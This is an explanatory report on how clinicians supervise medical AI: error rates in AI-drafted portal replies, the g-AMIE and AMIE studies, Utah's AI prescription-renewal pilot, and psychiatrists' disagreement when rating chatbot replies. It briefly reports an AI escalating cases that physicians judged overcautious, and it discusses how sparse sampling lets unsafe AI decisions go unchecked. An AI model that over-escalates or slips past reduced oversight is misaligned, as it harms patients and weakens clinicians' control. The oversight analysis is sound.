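Small models trained only on past conversations asked about symptoms in 2% of drafts, but a prompt that listed the kinds of content raised this to 26%, so better instructions can fix part of the problem. This count excluded the large commercial models, and the study used models from 2025, so the strongest current ones may ask about symptoms more often. The study also covered only one rural hospital system.

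### Drafts in everyday use

In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) studied AI-drafted replies to real patient messages at Stanford, written between October 2024 and January 2025. A physician checked 100 of the drafts and found at least one error in 57. This is not the general error rate, because the researchers picked half of the 100 from drafts that an automated checker had flagged.

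The figures imply a rough minimum error rate of about 30%. Even if all 50 flagged drafts were faulty, at least 7 of the 50 unflagged ones must have been faulty too. The checker flagged around a fifth of a larger sample, so the estimate weights the two groups in that proportion. It rests on one physician's judgement, and many of the errors were departures from the clinic's usual way of handling a request, which are less dangerous than a missed blood clot. The better of the two versions of the checker found only 58% of the specific errors that the physician identified, so it couldn't replace her.

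Other models do better on some messages. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing the source of each reply. Drafts from Epic, the company whose record software Stanford uses, averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from two systems managed in-house averaged 4.27 and 4.39. The study did not establish whether the drafts were clinically safe or measure editing time.

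Better AI drafts could make physicians less watchful, as Biro's team warned, but they would probably still be worthwhile. Suppose a physician uses 100 drafts a week, one in five is faulty, and she misses two thirds of the errors. She sends about 13 faulty replies. If only one draft in 50 were faulty and she missed nine errors out of ten, she would send about two. But she would then catch almost no errors, and patients' safety would depend on the model.

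The largest question about live use is whether AI drafts save time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages do little for provider burnout* describes a 2026 study of Epic's drafting tool at Columbia University's medical centre. Patients got answers 29.5% sooner when clinicians used the tool, but overall response times rose by 8.6% after its introduction. Clinicians probably use drafts mostly for easy messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway, so the 29.5% figure may overstate the tool's benefit. After-hours work didn't fall meaningfully, and it increased for messages that arrived outside clinic hours.

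One cause may be that the software writes drafts nobody needs. At a large New York health system, it wrote drafts for every message, including the 80% that got no reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The 75 professionals in that study used 19.4% of drafts. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per response. So out of 100 messages, perhaps 20 get a reply and four of those start from a draft, which saves 80 seconds. A clinician who glances for one second at each of the 80 unneeded drafts loses that saving.

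How often clinicians send drafts unchanged matters more for safety, but there is little evidence on it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in live pilots nearly all drafts needed edits before sending. That sounds safer than the result of the Biro simulation, but clinicians in live pilots choose which drafts to use, and an edit may only add a greeting. Neither Garcia's team nor the Columbia researchers set out to measure harm to patients.

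Hospitals may already hold the data they need to find out whether physicians catch errors in AI drafts. Stanford's system stored the patient's message, the draft and the final reply, and researchers extracted nearly 147,000 complete sets from about three months. A hospital with such records could count the drafts that went out unchanged, have physicians check a sample of them for errors, and see whether those patients needed emergency care in the following days.

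### Does it have to be the patient's own physician?

Medical training was clearly not enough in the Biro simulation, since any physician should recognise ketoacidosis as an emergency. Specialist training didn't stop the Boston oncologists' replies from becoming more like the drafts either. But a general physician covering for an oncologist may not know which side effects of radiotherapy are dangerous, and would have even less reason to doubt a draft that understates them. Messages about specialist treatment should therefore go to someone in that specialty, though a specialist won't necessarily read carefully.

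Knowing the patient also helps reviewers. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation of a human-in-the-loop telemedicine communication support system* looked at how staff changed the system's suggested messages to patients. Staff made few changes to reminders about appointments and missing measurements, apart from adding things like birthday wishes. They heavily rewrote messages about abnormal values, mentioning earlier phone calls, asking for results from other doctors and sometimes making the advice more urgent. Some of these changes drew on knowledge of the patient that the system didn't have. A reviewer who had never dealt with the patient would have had to search the record for that knowledge, and might not have known to look.

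The simulations can't show how much it helps to know the patient, because their patients were fictional. The closest evidence comes from Dartmouth researchers, who collected three clinicians' replies to the same 40 messages. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would have cut editing by only 24%, about as much as the best AI draft. The clinicians differed most on treatment plans and on what patients should do if their symptoms changed. Some of these differences are stylistic, but a patient whose own physician is away may get noticeably different advice from a colleague, with or without AI.

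The patient's own physician is thus the best reviewer for new symptoms, abnormal results and changes in treatment. If she is away, her replacement should at least read the recent notes before the draft. Patients seem to want a similar division of work. TechTarget's *What do patients think of AI in patient portal messages?* describes a survey of 1,185 people in which 63.1% would wait for a professional to answer a medical question, while 57.4% preferred a faster AI reply about things like appointments and refills.

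In TechTarget's *What patients want in AI-drafted patient portal messages*, nearly all of 40 patients interviewed insisted that a clinician check drafts first, and the researchers recommended software that prevents clinicians from sending drafts they haven't reviewed. Such software can confirm that a clinician opened a draft, but it would not have stopped the faulty replies in the Biro simulation, where the physicians were shown every draft.

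### Which messages can nurses review?

Nurses already answer many of the patient messages. In Garcia's pilot, each gastroenterology nurse sent about 247 replies in five weeks, while each gastroenterology physician or similar practitioner sent about 19. The nurses started from drafts 29% of the time and were keen to recommend the tool, but the physicians were not. Primary care nurses disliked it, but there were too few of them to draw conclusions. Lee, Richards and colleagues point out in *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* that earlier studies mixed drafts for nurses, medical assistants and physicians, so it is hard to tell which group the drafts suit.

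Messages about scheduling, refills of established medicines and reminders are good candidates for review by nurses or trained assistants, which would also save physicians time. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study in which physicians spent the most time per message on edits about clinical interpretation, but the most total time on scheduling edits because these were so frequent.

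A dangerous message may look routine. A patient who asks to move Thursday's appointment may mention in the last line that her calf is swollen and painful, which can be a sign of a blood clot. None of the four categories in Stanford's pilot marked a message as urgent, and a draft about appointment times could distract the reviewer from that last line. Triage nurses are well suited to reviewing these messages because their job is to decide how quickly a patient needs to be seen. They could read the patient's message before opening the draft, handle routine requests themselves and escalate new symptoms to the physician.

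## Can a physician supervise an AI that interviews patients?

AMIE, the Google system that the Boston clinic tried out, spends most of a conversation asking the questions that a physician would ask, which AI-drafted replies to patients' messages rarely include. A physician who supervises it has to judge the whole interview, including whether the AI asked about the right things, recorded the answers correctly and drew sensible conclusions. She can watch the interview live, or review it afterwards before the patient gets any advice. If the AI proves reliable enough, she may check only some of its cases, as Utah plans to allow for prescription renewals.

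### An interview that withholds advice

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a "guardrailed" version of AMIE. It interviews the patient by text chat but should never give her individual medical advice, which the researchers define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to her, such as a test, drug or referral. g-AMIE first collects her symptoms and history, then lists possible diagnoses and asks further questions to tell them apart. It then summarises what she has told it, asks her to correct any mistakes, and explains that a physician will receive the transcript. A separate AI program screens each message before she sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice.

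g-AMIE then writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements such as her temperature (objective), the likely diagnoses and the reasons for them (assessment), and the next steps (plan). It also drafts a message to the patient. The physician sees the transcript, note and message side by side, and can edit the note and the message. She then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

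The physician reviews the advice before the patient receives it. But the interview is over by the time she reads it, so if g-AMIE didn't ask about chest pain, she can't ask the patient herself. If the interview reveals an emergency, the patient also can't wait for the physician to reach the case. Physicians who tried the system said they wanted more options, such as phoning the patient, ordering tests or calling an ambulance.

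It is also hard to tell questions from advice. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from earlier AMIE conversations and agreed 80% of the time on whether a turn contained individual advice. In one g-AMIE interview, the AI told a patient that a more detailed log of her blood pressure would be helpful, which a strict reader could call a recommendation.

### Sixty simulated patients

To test the arrangement, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant (clinicians who can diagnose and treat patients, in many places under a physician's supervision). The human interviewers followed the same rules as g-AMIE, so they also had to withhold advice, write a SOAP note and draft a message. Twenty physicians with more experience then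 reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and independent physicians rated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewing physician accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
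| Raters judged the overall result good | 68% | 43% | 35% |

g-AMIE's plans were better than the clinicians' but still weak. An AI grader found that they included 39% of the next steps that the scenarios called for, compared with 33–34% for the human groups. g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs that the examiners had listed for each case, more than either human group. A good clinician wouldn't ask about every sign on such a list, but a reviewer can't tell from the transcript what the patient would have said about the others.

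The reviewing physicians didn't reliably improve g-AMIE's work. According to the raters, the reviewers' edits made its diagnoses better in four of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13, whereas edits improved the early-career physicians' diagnoses in 12 scenarios. Part of this gap would be expected by chance, because a good list of diagnoses has more room to get worse than a poor one. Still, the raters thought the reviewers had failed to edit g-AMIE's message appropriately in 43% of cases.

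Many of the edits shortened g-AMIE's notes, which were much longer than the clinicians'. Physicians deleted the reasons for each diagnosis, for example, which makes a note quicker to read, but the next clinician may want those reasons. Edits that added a warning or made the advice more urgent probably mattered more for safety, and physicians made them for all three groups. They also corrected false details, which were about as common in g-AMIE's notes as in the clinicians'. In one case g-AMIE overlooked pain in a patient's upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. Vedadi and colleagues report that reviewers could consistently correct such errors, unlike the physicians who missed most of the planted errors in AI-drafted portal replies. Having the transcript next to the note may have helped, but the researchers planted no errors, so they couldn't measure how many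 the reviewers missed.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier AMIE study. It took slightly longer than reviewing a case from the human groups, probably because g-AMIE's notes were longer. The physicians found the editing mentally demanding.

The comparison with clinicians is weaker than it looks in the table. The clinicians had not been trained to interview by text while withholding their opinion, and physicians in particular learn to link their questions to a diagnosis and discuss it with the patient. The reviewers were also new to this workflow, so practice might improve their edits. A single rater judged whether each interview contained advice, and Google's parent company funded the study and employed its authors. The results are good evidence that an AI can prepare a case for a physician to review, but they don't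 show that patients would be safer with g-AMIE and a reviewer than with an ordinary appointment.

### A physician at every chat

The Boston study, at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, had real patients and much closer supervision. AMIE told patients its possible diagnoses directly, while an internist watched each of the 100 chats live and judged that none met the criteria for stopping it. But supervisors did speak up three times, Brodeur and colleagues report, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet.

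The study had no stops in 100 chats, which rules out a true rate above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. If 3% of all such chats needed to be stopped, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an event. A clinic with 10,000 chats a year might therefore have to stop as many as 300 of them. It would take about 3,000 chats without a stop to lower the limit to one in 1,000.

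Even 3% is optimistic for two reasons. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 encounters, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash to reduce delays. Each model therefore handled only about 50 chats, which puts the limit for either one at about 6%. The study also counts only the chats that supervisors stopped, and they may have missed some they should have stopped. If they recognised only half of the dangerous chats, the limit for dangerous chats would double.

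The patients were also lower-risk than average. Clinic staff had already judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the study excluded anyone with a known pregnancy or a mental health complaint. Two people got through this screening because they wanted to discuss a different concern from the one they had given when booking, and the researchers excluded them once this came up in the chat. A clinic that relies on booking reasons to keep unsuitable patients away from an AI would have the same problem. The patients also knew that a physician was watching, so they may have been less likely to argue with AMIE or test its limits.

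The physician who saw the patient later was a second check, but not a dependable one. In 16 of the 60 surveys these clinicians completed, they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the appointment. They did need to use their own judgment, because AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases but ranked it first in only 55. These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because in about half the cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and clinicians usually had access to AMIE's list when they made it.

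Live supervision doesn't save physicians time, because a physician has to attend the whole chat and then talk to the patient. Vedadi and colleagues describe a compromise at the health company Alan, whose chatbot Mo answers patients while a general practitioner rates every reply within 15 minutes. The physician can edit a reply or take over the chat, and can presumably follow several chats at once. But a patient may act on a bad reply before the physician has read it.

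### Utah's plan to check fewer prescriptions

Since January 2026, Utah has let an AI from the company Doctronic handle requests to renew prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets terms for an AI that renews prescriptions. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label of her current medicine. The software compares this information with records from Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, and the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and recent laboratory tests. If the AI finds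 that clinical guidelines support a renewal, it can authorise 30, 60 or 90 more days of the medicine. It can't start a new medicine or change a dose, and it must pass the case to a clinician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose.

The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). It excludes pain medicines, ADHD drugs and injectables.

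Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. Healthesystems explains that a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, clinicians review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the medicine. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a second company, Legion, must have its AI pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

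| Legion's requests | When a physician checks | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy gets it | Over 98% |
| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterwards | Over 99% |
| Later requests | A random sample each month | None stated |

TechTarget reports that in Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The AI escalated the other 28%, and physicians considered 31% of those escalations overcautious. So out of 100 requests, the AI would have renewed six or seven prescriptions against a physician's judgement and escalated about nine that it could have handled itself.

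These disagreements may not have been dangerous. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote on a status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents and that Doctronic's analysis put the risk in the disputed cases at "minor-to-moderate" at most. But patients may not notice harm that builds up slowly, such as declining kidney function, or connect it to a renewal. The data also come from Doctronic's own physicians, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. The state has begun an independent review, and its slides list further changes, including stricter requirements on health records and the removal of one drug.

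In a letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot to be suspended and complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it is best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician still reviewed every refill. That review is a good reason not to stop the first phase, but the reason won't apply once physicians review renewals only afterwards. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the experiment also included the companies Nolla and August AI, and that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

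### What should a company prove before physicians check less?

To exceed Utah's threshold of 98% agreement on 250 requests, Legion's AI can disagree with physicians at most four times. Doctronic's 91% agreement would fall well short of that threshold. But agreement is only useful if the physician forms her own opinion. If she sees the AI's recommendation first, automation bias will push her towards it, and a high score may only mean that she was in a hurry. Reviewers should therefore decide at least some cases before seeing the AI's answer.

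Two physicians should also judge some of the same cases independently. If they agree with each other only 93% of the time, the AI has probably influenced a reviewer who agrees with it 98% of the time. Planting a few bad recommendations, such as a renewal for a patient who has mentioned a serious side effect, would show how many errors the reviewers catch.

The 250 cases also have to cover the ways the AI could fail. With about 190 drugs, 250 patients average little more than one per drug, and some drugs may not come up at all. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a stricter rule, in which physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. The difference matters for safety because an AI that handles blood-pressure tablets well may still miss the signs that someone on an antidepressant is getting worse.

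Agreement is also weak evidence about rare harm. Even if physicians found no dangerous renewal among the first 1,250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400 by the rule of three. Random sampling afterwards is unlikely to find such cases. If an AI renews 10,000 prescriptions a month and ten of them are dangerous, a random sample of 200 has only an 18% chance of including even one, and by then the patient may have taken the medicine. Sampling can show that an AI has become worse overall, but it does little to protect an individual patient.

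A sensible scheme would therefore keep checking the riskier renewals before release, such as those for patients who take many medicines, and sample the rest. It would also use reports from pharmacists in Utah, who can see which renewals came from the AI (Drug Topics, 2026) and can refer any of them to a Doctronic physician. The state could also check whether patients went to hospital in the weeks after a renewal. Full review should resume whenever the company adds a drug or changes the underlying model, as the Boston researchers did halfway through their study.

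Checking only a sample of cases is much harder to justify for diagnostic interviews like AMIE's. With a renewal, a clinician has already chosen the medicine and the dose, and the AI mainly looks for reasons to stop. An interview can lead to almost any diagnosis, so 1,250 cases would include very few examples of each dangerous diagnosis. The Boston study is far too small to justify sampling, and the g-AMIE study tested a system in which every case was reviewed.

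### How many patients can one physician cover?

A physician can supervise only one interview at a time if she watches live. Reviewing cases after the interview lets her handle more patients, but not as many as companies might hope. If a text consultation takes 20 minutes and reviewing a g-AMIE case takes 40% less time, she could handle 40 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 24. She could go faster by skipping the transcript, but then she would have little chance of noticing if the note left out a patient's abdominal pain.

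Sampling saves more time, but escalations limit the savings. Suppose that 10,000 patients a month request a renewal, a routine check takes three minutes, and an escalated case takes ten because the physician may have to phone the patient. The proportions come from Utah, but the times are invented. Checking every case takes about 827 hours a month, or five full-time physicians. Checking all the escalated cases and 5% of the AI's recommended renewals takes about 485 hours, or three physicians. Escalated cases account for 467 of those hours.

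The company would then have a strong incentive to make its AI escalate less. Avoiding just the 31% of escalations that physicians considered overcautious would save another 145 hours. But an AI that escalates less would probably also fail to escalate some cases that needed a physician. The prescriptions in those cases would go straight to the pharmacy, with a one in 20 chance that anyone checks them afterwards.

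## How well can psychologists and psychiatrists judge an AI's replies?

A psychiatrist who reviews a chatbot's reply to someone in despair has little to check her judgement against, unlike a physician reviewing a prescription renewal, who can consult guidelines and laboratory results. The psychiatrist may also never learn what the person did next. Researchers therefore ask several clinicians to judge the same reply and see whether they agree. If they often disagree, the decision about a reply depends on which clinician reviews it.

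### Measuring agreement

Inter-rater reliability is the extent to which different raters judge the same item the same way. When the judgements are scores, researchers often measure it with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items. An ICC of 1 means the raters give each item identical scores, while an ICC close to 0 means the scores depend almost entirely on the rater or on chance. By a common rule of thumb, an ICC below 0.40 is poor.

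In this invented example, three psychiatrists score three chatbot replies from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient psychiatrist | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Middling psychiatrist | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Strict psychiatrist | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three psychiatrists rank the replies in the same order, but the scores vary as much between psychiatrists as between replies, so the ICC is only 0.5. A company that only wants to find the worst reply can use any of the three. But if it blocks every reply that scores below 3, the lenient psychiatrist blocks none, the middle one blocks one and the strict one blocks two.

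### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, tested how much psychiatrists agree about real AI output. They wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten kinds of risk such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and eating disorders. The messages varied in how serious the problem was and how openly the user described it. For example, one user says he is drinking far more than before, while another mentions only that his after-work routine has become more elaborate.

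GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then separately scored the 360 replies on eight factors without knowing which model wrote each one. "Boundaries" in the table means how clearly the reply states the AI's limits and says when the user needs professional help.

| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Mean score from A | From B | From C |
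|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical next steps | 0.274 | 0.532 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
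| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

A single psychiatrist's scores were unreliable on every factor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores improved reliability, because random errors partly cancel out, but no factor reached 0.60, the level researchers usually call good.

Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. On average, a score for a reply about suicidal thoughts was 0.598 points from the three psychiatrists' mean, compared with 0.461 for replies about ADHD. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of a point. The psychiatrists disagreed a lot about every topic, and replies about hallucinations produced slightly more disagreement (0.602) than those about suicide.

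### Three outlooks on the same reply

The researchers then interviewed each psychiatrist for up to an hour and found that the psychiatrists disagreed about what makes a good reply. Suppose a man writes that his family would be better off without him. The chatbot says it is sorry he feels this way, gives him a crisis number and urges him to see a professional.

Psychiatrist A puts safety first and asks whether a reply could hurt someone. This one couldn't, at least not directly, so A would probably pass it. Psychiatrist B cares most about whether the man will go on to get help. B told the interviewers that a "perfectly 'safe' response" can be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again, and might well say that about this one. Psychiatrist C would want to know what the man can afford, whom he might consult and how his community thinks about suicide. Because the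 chatbot has none of this information, C expects it to remind him that it is an AI and not a professional, and would mark this reply down for not doing so.

These views are all reasonable, and they explain much of the disagreement about boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 for boundaries. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy, and C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 replies that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would help, because one psychiatrist would have to give up a clinical philosophy. They also object to averaging the scores, since averaging A's 4 and C's 2 gives a 3, a score that neither of them agrees with.

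The scoring guide may have caused part of the problem. A 2 on boundaries is for a reply that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment, while a 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and a recommendation of professional care. A reply that recommends a professional but has no disclaimer fits neither description. If the raters had instead answered two yes-or-no questions, whether the reply said it came from an AI and whether it recommended professional care, A and C would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether a disclaimer is essential, but a company or regulator can settle that once for everybody.

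The harm scores are also hard to interpret. In the guide, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so C's averages of 4.73 and 4.78 should mean that C saw the least danger. Jafari and colleagues take them to mean that C saw the most. Either they misread the scores or C used the scale backwards. If C did, that would have lowered the ICCs for harm, but they would be low anyway if nearly all the replies were safe, because the psychiatrists would have little real variation to detect.

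The study is also a narrow basis for conclusions about the profession, because it used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. Each scored every reply only once, so some of the apparent disagreement between them may be inconsistency in each person's own scoring. They saw single replies, not whole conversations. The researchers acknowledge these limits and call the study an existence proof, meaning it shows that serious disagreement can happen but not how common it is. Such disagreement would not be surprising in psychiatry, though. In field trials of the profession's diagnostic manual, agreement between clinicians who examined the same patients ranged from 0.20 to 0.78, depending on the diagnosis, on a scale where 0 is chance level.

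### Do clinicians agree on whether a reply is dangerous?

A reviewer usually has to decide whether to step in, rather than whether a reply scores a 3 or a 4 for empathy. Clinicians seem to agree more on that decision if someone has defined in advance what counts as a failure.

Bentley, Belli and colleagues, in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had AI models play users with different levels of suicide risk in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Three licensed clinicians from a group of six read each conversation in full and filled in a 30-item form, with items such as whether the chatbot had put at least one direct question about safety and whether it had given a specific crisis resource. Their answers determined a rating, such as "best practice" or "high potential for harm", on each of five dimensions. Agreement was 0.77 after correcting for chance, far better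 than in the psychiatrists' study.

The clinicians still disagreed in about a quarter of comparisons. The most common disagreement was also the most serious, with one clinician choosing "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". The rating form may explain this, because a single serious failure decides the rating for the whole dimension. A clinician who overlooks a missing crisis number can therefore give the best rating to a reply that another clinician gives the worst.

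The study doesn't prove that the form produced the better agreement. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, which also employed the researchers, and they got feedback after every 30 conversations. A hospital or chatbot company could train its reviewers the same way, but it would need to check that they weren't just learning to share one another's mistakes.

Two other results are less impressive once chance agreement is considered. In *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support*, Rahman, Badawi and colleagues (2026) asked three clinicians to rate 267 AI replies on seven factors. When the researchers grouped the scores as inadequate (1 or 2) or adequate (3 to 5), all three clinicians agreed 96% of the time. But a set of AI programs had already improved these replies, and most scored near the top. If each clinician had marked one score in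 75 as inadequate at random, all three would still have agreed 96% of the time.

Chance may also explain much of the 71–77% agreement among the clinicians who judged for OpenAI whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. If they rated half of the replies desirable, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and their actual agreement would be about halfway between chance and perfect. If they rated 80% desirable, guessing at that rate would produce 68% agreement, and the clinicians would have done only slightly better. OpenAI hasn't published the percentage they rated desirable. It chose difficult conversations for these tests, so agreement about everyday replies may be higher.

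Clinicians can agree with each other and still be wrong. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari's team that the profession is only 54% accurate at predicting suicide risk, and a meta-analysis the team cites found clinicians' predictions only marginally better than chance. In Bentley's study, the clinicians' estimate of a simulated user's risk differed from the script in 59 of 208 ratings, and 53 of those estimates were too low. The AI playing the user may have failed to convey the danger, but distressed people often do too.

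### Staff behind a therapy chatbot

The trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed by Dartmouth researchers to treat mental illness, shows what supervision involves with real patients. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) describes the recruitment of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), 106 of them received Therabot and the rest went on a waiting list. Symptoms improved significantly more in the Therabot group after both four and eight weeks.

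Staff intervened 15 times because of safety concerns, such as a patient expressing suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including some that gave medical advice. If each safety concern involved a different patient, about one patient in seven needed staff to step in.

Accounts differ on when staff read the messages. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before Therabot sent it. But according to an account from Medscape, a medical news site, reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2025), staff contacted patients directly after an inappropriate reply, which they would rarely have needed to do if they had approved each reply first. MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* adds that Jacobson, one of Therabot's designers, monitored all the messages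 himself. Staff therefore probably read the replies during or after the conversations.

Therabot also had an emergency procedure, described in CrisisTalk, a publication about crisis care. The chatbot kept talking to a patient at high risk while a flashing button offered to connect her to a crisis line or 911, and a member of the care team called or texted her to assess the danger. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use rose at times such as the middle of the night, so someone had to be awake to respond.

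Staff can read every message in a trial, but not in a popular product. In the trial, about 100 patients sent an average of 260 messages each, and staff found roughly one inappropriate reply per 2,000 messages. At half a minute per message and its reply, a reviewer would spend more than two hours on each patient. If 100,000 patients sent that many messages in four weeks, a company would need about 1,350 full-time reviewers.

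The trial can't show how much the supervision achieved, because every patient who used Therabot had it. The improvement in symptoms came from a supervised chatbot, so a company that sells a similar chatbot without supervision can't claim the same evidence. The 13 corrections also cover only the mistakes that staff noticed.

### Kaiser's questionnaire

NUHW (2026), the union that represents therapists at the health plan Kaiser Permanente, alleges in a complaint to state and federal regulators that software now does mental-health triage in Northern California with no clinician checking it.

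Patients there used to speak by phone to a licensed therapist for 10 to 15 minutes. The therapist asked about self-harm, made a preliminary diagnosis and could send the patient to an emergency room or book an urgent appointment. According to the union, even licensed therapists needed four weeks of supervised training for the job and about a year to become fully competent at it.

Since 2023, patients who think they have anxiety or depression have been able to fill in an online form with 15 multiple-choice questions. Eight come from the PHQ-9, a standard nine-item depression questionnaire. The form leaves out the ninth item, about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. Nobody asks patients whether they have such thoughts, but the form's opening page tells those who do to phone their clinic.

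The union documented four tests with screenshots. In one, the patient had the most severe scores possible. The form offered her a choice of therapists but did not say how soon she should be seen. Mild and moderate scores led to the same virtual therapy company.

In *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (CalMatters, 2026), Kaiser says that the tool "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity" and that patients can phone a person instead. A company blog post says that a health care professional reviews the answers and that patients get a response within four hours. But timestamps on the union's screenshots show recommendations appearing within seconds. This is good evidence that the form makes referrals before a clinician could have read the answers, though someone may still read them later.

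The union also alleges that clerks without a clinical licence now triage patients by phone, typically in under three minutes. Kaiser told Healthcare Brew (2025) that its appointment clerks don't do clinical triage. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the union's members would do the work that the form replaces and Kaiser would have to pay them. They have been negotiating a contract for over a year, and KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health* (2026) reported in September that they still had no deal. The state regulator is investigating.

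The questions on the form matter more to a patient than whether it counts as AI. Two people who tick the same boxes get the same referral, whereas two therapists on the phone may hear the same voice differently, one as despairing and the other as tired. But a therapist can ask about suicide and keep asking if the patient plays down her symptoms. A Kaiser therapist told CalMatters that playing down symptoms is common in depression.

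Restoring the phone calls would take staff that Kaiser may struggle to find. Calls of 10 to 15 minutes would occupy four to six full-time clinicians for every thousand patients a week. In the Los Angeles Times article *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice*, Robert Boykin of the industry group TechNet criticises a California bill on AI in mental health care for putting a "clinician bottleneck" in front of tools that help patients reach care faster. A compromise that needs fewer staff would be to add the missing question and have a clinician make a same-day call to anyone who answers yes to it or scores in the severe range.

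### One reviewer, two reviewers or a protocol

A written protocol is best for things reviewers can observe in the text, such as whether the chatbot asked about suicide, described a method or gave a crisis number that works where the user lives. Software can help check for these. In Bentley's study, AI judges using the same form as the clinicians agreed with the majority of them about as well as the clinicians agreed with one another. But the AI judges missed 15–23% of the clinicians' ratings in the most harmful category, so a company shouldn't rely on them alone.

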